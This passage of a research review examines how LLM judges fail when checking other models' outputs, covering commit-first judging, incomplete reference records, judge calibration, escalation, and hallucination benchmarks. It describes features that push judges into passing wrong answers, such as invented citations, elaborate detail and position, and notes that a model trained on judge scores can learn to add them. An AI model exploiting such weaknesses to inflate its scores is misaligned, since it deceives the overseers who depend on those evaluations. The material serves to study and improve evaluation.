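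A judge may also rely too much on the text it is checking, as the weaker judges did when they adopted a proposer's rule for a puzzle. Commit-first judging guards against this by having the judge solve the task before it sees the candidate answer. The judge cannot then revise its solution, and it accepts the candidate only if the two match, so a persuasive explanation cannot change what the judge considers correct.

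*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites a study by Zhou of judges that commit to their own answer before seeing the candidate answer. These judges accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for judges that reasoned step by step with the candidate answer in view. Gozel found 24 relevant default judge setups in eight popular evaluation toolkits, none of which commits first. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

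Gozel tested the method on small programming tasks. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs in 12 rounds, and the two best-scoring programs from each round guided the next. Half of the score came from a few visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed whether the programs worked. The table shows, for each of two runs, how many faulty programs still scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

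| Task | Judge sees the program first | Judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping or touching number ranges | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the winning program also merged ranges that do not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. When the judge had not written its own solution, it found the faulty line, described what it did and praised it as correct. Having the judge commit to its own solution first solved the problem because that solution was correct in the cases where Gozel recorded it.

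On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted badly written durations that it should have rejected, and it passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. Programs that shared the mistake then matched the judge's answer. In one run, the programs ended up with an average score of 0.99 while also passing only two-thirds of the hidden tests. The other run recovered to 95.8%, so the programs don't always end up with the judge's error.

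As an easy precaution, Gozel suggests having the judge solve a sample of tasks and checking its answers before relying on commit-first judging. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the duration task in none of three attempts, and commit-first judging did have trouble with that task. But it solved the range task in only one of three attempts, and commit-first judging still worked perfectly there. With so few attempts, the check gives only a rough warning, and the success on ranges may have depended partly on the judge committing to a good answer.

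The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task all three times. As an ordinary judge that saw the program first, it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. The most capable model overall is therefore not always the best judge for a task.

These experiments involved code, but the same problem could arise when a judge checks an answer against a document. A judge might first use the source to answer the free-trial question itself and overlook the condition that only new users can get an extension. If it then relied on its own reading to grade other answers, it would reject an answer that includes the condition and accept one that omits it.

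### Records with missing entries

Some systems give the judge extra help, such as a record of which documents are still in force. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied what happens when that record is incomplete. They used internet standards called RFCs, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which document replaced which.

Each question asked which document specified a certain standard on a given date. The researchers took 48 replacements and wrote one wrong answer for each, citing the older document after a newer one had replaced it. They also wrote three kinds of correct answer:

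- one citing the newer document;
- one citing the older document on a date before its replacement existed;
- one citing a different older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that stated the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In some tests, the judge also received a line from the record. It got credit for catching an error only if it said that the cited document had been replaced.

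With a correct record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but a program that looked up each document would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
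|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different, partly overlapping set of 24. The judges passed most of the missed answers without objection. Gemini even missed two cases in which the newer document's title stated that the older one was now "Historic".

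The judges had some reason to trust the record, since the prompt presented it as a lookup and did not suggest that it might be incomplete. But the judges also caught fewer errors when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. An omission was enough to make them overlook evidence they could use when they had only the texts.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches that Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude had lost, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered only 5 of its 13 lost catches. The warning also brought back false alarms on answers about documents that had been updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of these 48 answers from the texts alone, none with the "in force" record, and 8 with the warning added. Gemini flagged 6, none and 6. The record was correct about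 these documents, so the judges seem to have switched from relying on it to ignoring it, without weighing it against the texts.

The judges left some conflicts between the record and the texts unreported because the reply format had no option for reporting them. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently noticed many of the conflicts before it could report them.

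Even when the judges caught errors from the texts alone, they may not have checked carefully. In a smaller pilot, Gemini correctly identified 11 of 24 replaced documents from the citation alone, presumably from memory. It probably did not need memory when it had the texts, because hiding the document numbers reduced the number it caught only from 22 to 20. A stronger concern is that the judges may have treated similar documents as replacements. Every updated document that they wrongly flagged as replaced from the texts alone had nearly the same title as the newer one. When a replacement had a different title, Claude caught only 7 of 15 errors and Gemma 2 of 15. A contract amendment can look very different from the contract it changes, so these judges might do worse on contracts than on internet standards.

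## Fabrications that receive high scores and confident verdicts

A judge can return both a score for the text, such as 5 out of 5 for faithfulness, and a confidence in its verdict, such as a 95% chance that "hallucinated" is the right label. It can be confident or unsure about any score, high or low.

A fabrication can get through because its score is too high, or because the judge is too confident in a wrong verdict.

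### Failed medical answers with passing scores

*CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges pass medical answers that experts had failed. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a small model trained for medicine), diagnosed 40 rare cases. Each case came in five versions, most with some clues removed. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns graded the answers from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, such as diagnostic accuracy, the alternatives considered and clarity of writing. The researchers collected 142 failures, outputs that the experts graded 0.25 or lower.

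Four models judged these failures. Each received the case, the grading rubric, the full answer and the correct diagnosis. The Hallucination Approval Rate is the share of failures that a judge passed with a score of at least 0.75:

Hallucination Approval Rate = failures scored 0.75 or higher ÷ all failures with a valid score

GPT-4o-mini passed 68 of 142 failures, so its rate is 68 ÷ 142, or 47.9%.

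| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Passed | Hallucination Approval Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100.0% |

In one case, the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. The answer named duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The experts gave this diagnosis 0, but automated judges gave it full marks even though their prompt contained the correct one.

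The overall rates combine different kinds of failure, because a low grade for reasoning or clarity also counted as a failure. GPT-4o-mini could compare each diagnosis with the correct one, and it passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses. But it passed 97.0% of the answers that failed for their handling of alternative diagnoses. Llama-3.1-8B did badly even on the simpler comparison, passing 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

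An approval rate for failures also can't show whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones, because a judge that passed everything would reach 100%, as HuatuoGPT did. Some of the answers HuatuoGPT judged were its own, and it gave those 0.882 on average, while the other judges gave them 0.786.

All four judges are small or old models, released in 2024 or early 2025, so these rates don't describe the newest ones.

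### Scores as errors accumulate

A graded score should at least fall as a text gets worse. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, using 100 questions typed into Google and reference answers taken mostly from Wikipedia. An LLM-based program wrote five versions of each answer, starting with a correct paraphrase and adding more errors each time. In an answer about US Independence Day, the first altered version moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next also changes the year to 1781, and in the last one the colonies break away from Spain. By that stage, the program has changed 80% of the facts, according to *Can We Trust the Judges?*, an account by Gatti Pinheiro, one of the researchers.

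The researchers then correlated each method's scores with the level of error. A Pearson correlation of −1 means scores fall in a straight line as errors accumulate, while a Kendall correlation of −1 means only that versions with more errors always score lower.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges that score directly | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Ragas, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
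| LLM splits the claims, small classifier checks them (two versions) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

Prometheus-v2, a small model trained specifically to grade text, was the worst of the six judges. Its average score barely changed from the correct answers to the worst ones. The Ragas score fell from about 1 to about 0.2, which matches the 20% of facts the program had left unchanged.

The test favors methods that split an answer into claims, because those methods count facts and the test makes answers worse by changing facts one group at a time. Correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. A judge that gave the five versions 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6 would have a perfect correlation of −1 and would still rate an answer full of errors at 4.6 out of 5. These judges are also small or old models.

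### What raises a score without adding evidence

Fluent writing is one reason a bad answer can score well. When M. and colleagues removed the most clues, the experts' grades for diagnostic accuracy dropped to 0.453, but GPT-4o-mini's grade for communication was still 0.881. A model can explain a wrong diagnosis clearly and in a well-organized way, so a judge that gives credit for clarity will often credit wrong answers.

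Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three other features on newer judges. They took pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and made the wrong one look better in one of three ways:

- **False references:** the wrong answer cites invented studies and institutions, while the correct one cites nothing.
- **Assertive wording:** the wrong answer sounds certain, while the correct one is full of hedges.
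- **Formatting:** the wrong answer has equations and labeled steps, while the correct one is plain text.

The table shows how often each judge still chose the correct answer, out of 500 pairs per test.

| Judge | False references | False references, after a warning | Assertive wording | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
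| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

False references misled the judges by far the most. Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the wrong answer in 21.2% of the pairs with false references, and Gemma 4 did no better than guessing. The judges might have gotten some of these pairs wrong anyway, and the main results include no unaltered pairs for comparison. But Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no mistakes in the test of assertive wording, which drew on the same collection of questions, so the false references probably caused most of its errors on these pairs.

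Warning the judge about false references helped all three models. The test may overstate the benefit, though, because the wrong answer was always the one with references. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. In practice, many citations are genuine, and this test can't show whether a warned judge would distrust those too.

Asking the judge to review its own verdict for bias worked less well than warning it in advance. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors on false references, the review corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. When reviewing, the judge typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still found no bias in its verdict because the answer was relevant to the question.

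A false reference can also make a model more suspicious. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, with and without citations. Adding fabricated citations to false claims made three models more accurate and three less accurate, with no clear change for the seventh. Adding them to true claims raised every model's error rate, by 3 to 22 percentage points. These models were responding to claims, not grading texts, but a judge that reacted the same way would raise false alarms as well as miss hallucinations.

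*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of an answer that cites a nonexistent telecommunications standard. A judge might score it above a correct answer without citations, and an engineer might then set up equipment according to the wrong answer.

Elaborate detail can also mislead a judge, though the strongest current models seem to resist it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. JEV chose the better of two answers 85.4% of the time when both had the same style, but 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

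*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that AI judges favored answers labeled as the work of an expert but almost never mentioned the label in their rationales.

Anyone who knows which features raise a judge's scores can add them on purpose. Training a model on those scores can also lead it to add them, even if no one intends it.

### A strong preference for the first text

A judge that compares two texts may also prefer one because of its position. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) found a case of this while testing a program that checks explanations of credit card recommendations. The model that writes the explanation must declare which evidence, names and numbers it used for each claim. The program compares these declarations with the data, checks that the evidence is of the right type, and deletes claims that fail. It doesn't check the prose itself, so it can miss an invented detail that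 the model didn't declare.

Gupta then asked GPT-4o which of two explanations was more useful. One contained only claims that had passed the program's checks. The other came from a model given a brief summary of the recommendation without the detailed evidence. GPT-4o judged each of 150 pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time.

GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 83% of the 300 comparisons, and in 66% of pairs it changed its choice when the order changed. In all or nearly all of those pairs, it chose the first explanation both times. In the 34% of pairs with a stable choice, the chosen explanation appeared first once and second once, so these pairs contribute 17 points to the 83%. The other 66 points must come from pairs in which GPT-4o chose the first explanation both times, which matches the share of pairs with a changed choice.

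When the order of the two explanations didn't affect its choice, GPT-4o mostly chose the unchecked one. This doesn't show that it favored fabrication, because it was asked about usefulness and wasn't shown the evidence. The checked explanation may also have read less smoothly after the program deleted claims from it.

GPT-4o's average confidence in these comparisons was 0.91. If one explanation in each pair was more useful, a judge that changes its choice is right only half the time. GPT-4o could therefore have been right in at most 67% of the comparisons (34% + 33%), so its confidence was at least 24 points too high, whichever explanations were better.

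### Measuring calibration

A judge is well calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

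Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 15 points. The judge is overconfident because its confidence is above its accuracy in both groups.

A low calibration error alone doesn't make confidence useful. If the judge had given all ten verdicts a confidence of 70%, its calibration error would be zero, since seven of the ten are right. But nobody could tell from those scores which three to recheck. To show that, confidence has to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help separate the two.

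### How overconfident judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured the calibration of 14 judges. It used JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions that each have one correct and one subtly wrong answer, so the judges had to pick the correct answer rather than detect hallucination. When the judges stated their confidence as a number, GPT-4.1 was right on 63.1% of questions, with a calibration error of 26.4 points. GPT-4o was right on 49.7%, with an error of 39.3 points. The weakest judge, Mistral-Nemo, was right on 20.3%, with an error of 74.2 points.

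Two other ways of measuring confidence didn't help GPT-4o. Its error was 47.1 points when confidence was the share of matching answers across ten attempts, and 45.1 points when it was based on the probabilities the model assigned to each choice. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 12.1 points to about 7 with either method.

Some of this overconfidence may come from the scoring. Guessing between two answers should be right half the time, so an accuracy of 20.3% is hard to explain unless the researchers used a stricter rule, such as requiring the judge to make the same choice with the answers in both orders. That would lower accuracy without lowering confidence, making the gap between them look larger.

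Tian and colleagues also proposed a new measure, the TH-Score. It looks only at verdicts with very high or very low confidence, in the main setting above 90% or below 10%, because people are most likely to act on those without checking:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in those ranges

The score is zero if these verdicts are right half the time, negative if they are right less often, and higher when there are more of them. GPT-4.1 had 38.0% of its verdicts in these ranges and was right on 83.5% of them, which gives a TH-Score of 15.1. The paper reports 7.55, and its other values are also about half of what the formula gives, which doesn't affect the ranking. A bigger limitation is that the formula never compares accuracy with confidence. GPT-4.1 gets a good score although it reported more than 90% confidence in most of these verdicts and was right on only 83.5%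 of them overall.

Newer judges do much better on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was wrong on only 2.0% of the JudgeBench verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence.

New models can still be badly overconfident when they have nothing to check a text against. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether 200 general responses contained hallucinations, without giving them a source. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only 56.0% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.96. JEV and GPT-4.1 mini agreed slightly less often, with average confidences of 0.91 and 0.94. JEV's confidence did not help identify its errors (AUROC 0.498). When the judges had a source document, all three agreed with about 69% of the labels on a set of summaries, but the texts were also different, so the source may not explain all of the improvement.

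### Escalating uncertain cases

Confidence is most useful for deciding which verdicts need a second look. In escalation, a system accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge or a person. With a threshold of 90%, the system would accept five of the ten verdicts in the example and escalate the other five. The escalated group contains two of the three errors, and a perfect reviewer would correct both. The third error, made with 95% confidence, would be accepted, so the system could get at most nine of the ten verdicts right.

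Li and colleagues tested this with JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. They chose a threshold of 0.9 on a small set of examples, then applied it to 1,610 new pairs of answers. The system escalated 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those JEV had misjudged. It reached 93.4% accuracy at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which reached 92.5%. The combination could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes.

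How well escalation works depends on how many errors the first judge makes with high confidence. The table shows the share of each judge's errors made with at least 90% confidence, on an easier and a harder benchmark.

| Judge | RewardBench (general preferences) | JudgeBench (difficult questions) |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

A 90% threshold would miss all of these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of the more accurate judges in the study, but it would be a poor first judge for escalation because most of its errors look just like its correct verdicts.

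Li and colleagues tested how well the judges detect hallucinations, using 3,000 answers from HaluEval, half of them hallucinated, and giving the judges the evidence for each. JEV made 171 errors with at least 90% confidence, roughly 45% of all its errors, and GPT-6 made 296, roughly 85% of its errors. But many of these may be due to wrong labels in the benchmark. When a member of the research team rechecked disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers, GPT-6's errors fell from 32 to 4 and JEV's from 30 to 10.

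Misleading style weakens escalation because it makes the first judge confidently wrong. Among pairs that JEV judged with at least 90% confidence, it was wrong on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. Raising the threshold to 99% solved most of the problem, but the system then had to escalate 76% of the pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate.

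Escalation also fails when the second judge makes the same mistake. GPT-6 repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. In a comparison that Li and colleagues cite, three inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

A threshold that works on one kind of task may fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the researchers' procedure chose a threshold of 0.7. The system scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench, which supplied only 32 of the 96 examples used to choose the threshold. In a later test on two new sets of questions, the researchers set a separate threshold for each, using 100 labeled examples and a more cautious rule. The system then matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of cases and saved only a quarter of the cost.

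### Using a confidence correction in another domain

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a simple formula can lower its confidence to match its accuracy. The most common one is temperature scaling, which needs a single number, T, chosen on labeled examples:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(confidence) ÷ T)

Here logit(p) is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and σ converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 moves confidence toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away from 50%. With T = 2, the ten-verdict judge's 95% confidence becomes 81% and its 75% becomes 63%. These are close to the true accuracies of 80% and 60%, so the calibration error falls from 15 points to about 2.

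The right T can vary widely between tasks. Li and colleagues fitted it separately for JEV on three benchmarks and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. A stated confidence of 95% would become 99% with a T of 0.65 and 66% with a T of 4.45. Even on new examples from the same benchmark, the correction improved JEV's probabilities for HaluEval but made them slightly worse for the other two. The high value for HaluEval may also partly reflect its faulty labels, since a wrong label makes a correct, confident verdict look like an overconfident error.

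Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted in one domain improves or worsens a judge's probability estimates in another. They used 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension and computer code. The judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The main results cover 448 transfers between domains with eight small judges. One of the correction methods, Platt scaling, resembles temperature scaling but can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

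| Correction | Fitted on | Made the probabilities worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 34% of transfers |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains together | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labeled answers from the new domain | 9% |

Platt scaling probably transfers worse because its shift depends on how many answers were correct in the original domain. The percentages are rough, since each domain had only 40 questions, but a few labels from the new domain seem to help more than a larger number from elsewhere.

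Corrections fitted on another domain did more harm to better judges, whose probabilities needed less correcting. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average, whereas Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the new domain improved them on average and never made them worse.

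Afrin and Shihab found that the difference between two domains in the share of correct answers predicted little about whether a correction would transfer. They also proved that this difference can't reliably predict transfer by itself. Suppose a judge gives half of all answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are accurate. In a second domain, the judge gives the same probabilities, but 75% of the answers given a 25% chance are correct, and only 25% of those given a 75% chance are. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, so the difference is zero, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

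Even a good correction can't show which confident verdicts are wrong. Temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but not their order, so the error at 95% in the ten-verdict example still ranks alongside the four correct verdicts.

The correction can also make a previously chosen threshold unsuitable. With T = 2, the judge's highest confidence is 81%, so a system with a threshold of 90% would escalate all ten verdicts. Afrin and Shihab saw a similar effect in a test that accepted any answer with a probability of at least 50%. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty for errors and answers set aside rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

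## How often judges miss hallucinations

Published recall figures for judges run from below 40% to above 95%. This range reflects differences in both the judges' ability and the tests' difficulty, so a score means little unless you know which texts the researchers picked and where the hallucinations came from.

### The design of five benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact is the pool of older, human-labeled collections from Godbole and Jia's study of shared words, which tested judges from 2024 or earlier.

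FaithBench contains ten LLMs' summaries of the same 75 passages, most of which are 106 to 380 words long. To get difficult cases, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors and kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The newest judge tested was OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, in which a judge reads a source and picks the better of two responses. The benchmark has 2,000 pairs in eight sets, two of which test faithfulness. For summaries, existing human ratings determine which response is more faithful. For many of the question-answering pairs, the researchers had an LLM write the unfaithful answer and reviewed the pairs by hand. A judge sees each pair in both orders and must be right both times, so guessing scores 25%. The 20 judges include DeepSeek-R1 and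 OpenAI's o1.

Chen and colleagues at Amazon built TRIVIA+ from questions that three LLMs answered using a supplied text, such as a Wikipedia article or a medical document. The texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The models hallucinated without being asked to. To find enough hallucinations, the researchers kept questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Trained annotators labeled every sentence, with up to six votes on each. The main judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

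*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a legal benchmark whose claims imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. An LLM wrote 3,396 such claims from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. It first wrote supported claims, then altered them to contradict the decision or to add something the decision doesn't mention. Each claim's label comes from the instruction the LLM was given. The only human check of the labels that Demir and Canbaz describe is their reading of 27 claims that at least six of their seven AI judges got wrong.

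| Benchmark | Basis of the labels | A leading judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Human annotation | Largest MiniCheck model | 77.4% balanced accuracy |
| FaithBench | Human annotation | Ragas with GPT-4o | 62.3% balanced accuracy |
| ContextualJudgeBench, answers | Human ratings and LLM instructions | o1 | 84.4% right in both orders |
| ContextualJudgeBench, summaries | Human ratings | o1 | 59.2% right in both orders |
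| TRIVIA+ | Human annotation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.1% recall, about 29% false alarms |
| PARCEL | LLM instructions | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% recall, under 1% false alarms |

Chen and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for TRIVIA+, but it can be calculated from the judge's precision, recall and accuracy. ContextualJudgeBench has no recall or false alarm rate because the judge only compares responses.

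Another of its sets bears on false acceptance, because the source doesn't answer the question and the judge must prefer a response that declines to answer over one that makes something up. o1 chose correctly in both orders of the two responses only 48.4% of the time, and o3-mini 34.4%. When the source did contain the answer, both judges preferred the real answer at least 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges favor responses with concrete content.

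### Results from newer judges

PARCEL is the only one of these five with results for models released after early 2025. The table shows how often each judge labeled a hallucinated claim as supported.

| Judge | Contradicted claims passed | Unmentioned claims passed | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% | 96.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% | 95.6% |
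| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% | 80.8% |

Six of the seven judges wrongly flagged 2% or less of the supported claims, and Llama 3.3 flagged 11%.

All seven judges rated unmentioned claims as faithful more often than contradicted ones. Unmentioned claims may be harder to catch because the judge can't point to a conflicting sentence and has to conclude that the source has nothing to support the claim. The overall recall figures therefore depend on the ratio of claims in PARCEL, which has two contradicted claims for every unmentioned one. If that ratio were reversed, Llama 3.3's recall would fall from 81% to 66%.

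The hardest alteration to detect added a relevant earlier case that the decision never cites. Llama 3.3 labeled only 24% of these claims correctly, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash, although searching the decision for the case name would catch most of them. Among contradictions, AI judges had the most trouble with claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

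Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because it may have been judging its own writing. It is the only model Demir and Canbaz name when describing how they prepared the claims.

Most of these judges did better than Verma's did on wrong-page citations and better than GPT-5 did in the test by Liu and colleagues, where it caught 84.4% of the planted errors with search tools and 58.2% without them. PARCEL is an easier task in some ways, because it gives the judge one claim and the full decision, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had to find every citation in an excerpt and look up the opinions themselves.

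Some of GPT-5's misses in that test had little to do with understanding the law. Liu and colleagues examined its misses on invented cases, mismatched case names and altered quotations. In 36.7% of these misses, the agent used up its 30 permitted steps before checking the citation, often after repeating the same search. In another 30.6%, it failed in ways such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. A higher step limit might raise recall without any change to the model's judgment.

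### Natural hallucinations and those written to order

Natural hallucinations take a lot of work to collect because people have to find them. Many researchers therefore ask an LLM to write false answers, which gives them as many labeled examples as they want. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, contains false answers that an early ChatGPT model wrote this way.

Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval with two benchmarks of natural hallucinations, TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth. They used labeled examples from each benchmark to train a detector based on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without training. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

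F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Benchmark | Hallucinations | Trained detector, F1 | Trained detector, recall | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written to order | 99.6% | 99.3% | 82.5% | 87.2% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 67.1% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 85.6% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 66.3% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 82.1% |

The trained detector was almost perfect on deliberately written hallucinations and much worse on natural ones. Chen and colleagues plotted the texts, using a language model to place similar ones close together. HaluEval's false answers formed their own groups, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with faithful answers. The detector probably did better on the deliberate hallucinations because it could learn what they look like without comparing them with the source.

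Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no such examples to learn from, and its recall was nearly the same on all three benchmarks. Its F1 fell mainly because precision drops when hallucinations are rarer. They make up half of HaluEval but, judging by the published scores, only about 18% of the RAGTruth test set. If half of the RAGTruth answers had been hallucinated, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given Claude an F1 of about 83% there, slightly higher than on HaluEval.

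The same adjustment raises the trained detector's F1 to about 78% on RAGTruth and 75% on TRIVIA+, still more than 20 points below its HaluEval score. Testing a detector on hallucinations written on request therefore overstates its ability if it was also trained on them. The results are much weaker evidence that such hallucinations are easier for a general-purpose judge to detect.

Results on ContextualJudgeBench suggest a difference for general-purpose judges too. o1 did much better on answers, where an LLM had written many of the unfaithful responses, than on summaries with human ratings. But the sources for the summaries were also about four times as long, which may explain some of the gap. On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell from 71.2% on texts under 1,000 characters to 62.1% on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 72.5% to 50.4%.

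### Hard cases and doubtful labels

Building a benchmark from cases where detectors disagree pushes their scores toward 50%, however good the detectors are. Suppose two judges each classify 90 of 100 texts correctly and make their mistakes on different texts. They disagree on 20 texts, and each is right about 10 of them. Both would score 50% on a benchmark made of those 20 texts.

FaithBench is less extreme because it used five detectors and kept some summaries on which they agreed. But one of the five was GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 56.2% partly reflects how Bao and colleagues chose the cases. OpenAI's o1-mini, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 61.2%. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to difficult summaries. The benchmark is useful for studying where judges fail, but 62% isn't a reliable forecast for a company that expects ordinary summaries.

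In FaithBench, four OpenAI judges all did worse with a step-by-step prompt than with a simple one, and GPT-4o fell to 52.2%. The comparison between prompts doesn't depend on the absolute scores. Bao and colleagues suspect that the judges hallucinated while reasoning and that this led to wrong verdicts.

People make mistakes when they label long texts, which also distorts the results. Individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right only about 77% of the time, even after two rounds of training. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes.

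Datasets made by telling a model to write hallucinations have different labeling problems. The model may write something the source supports, and an answer labeled faithful may contain an unintended hallucination that nobody noticed. If 10 of 100 claims labeled as hallucinated are actually faithful, a perfect judge flags the other 90 and gets a recall of 90%. Labeling errors matter more as judges improve. On HaluEval, rechecking the disputed labels in a sample removed most of the mistakes attributed to GPT-6 Astra.

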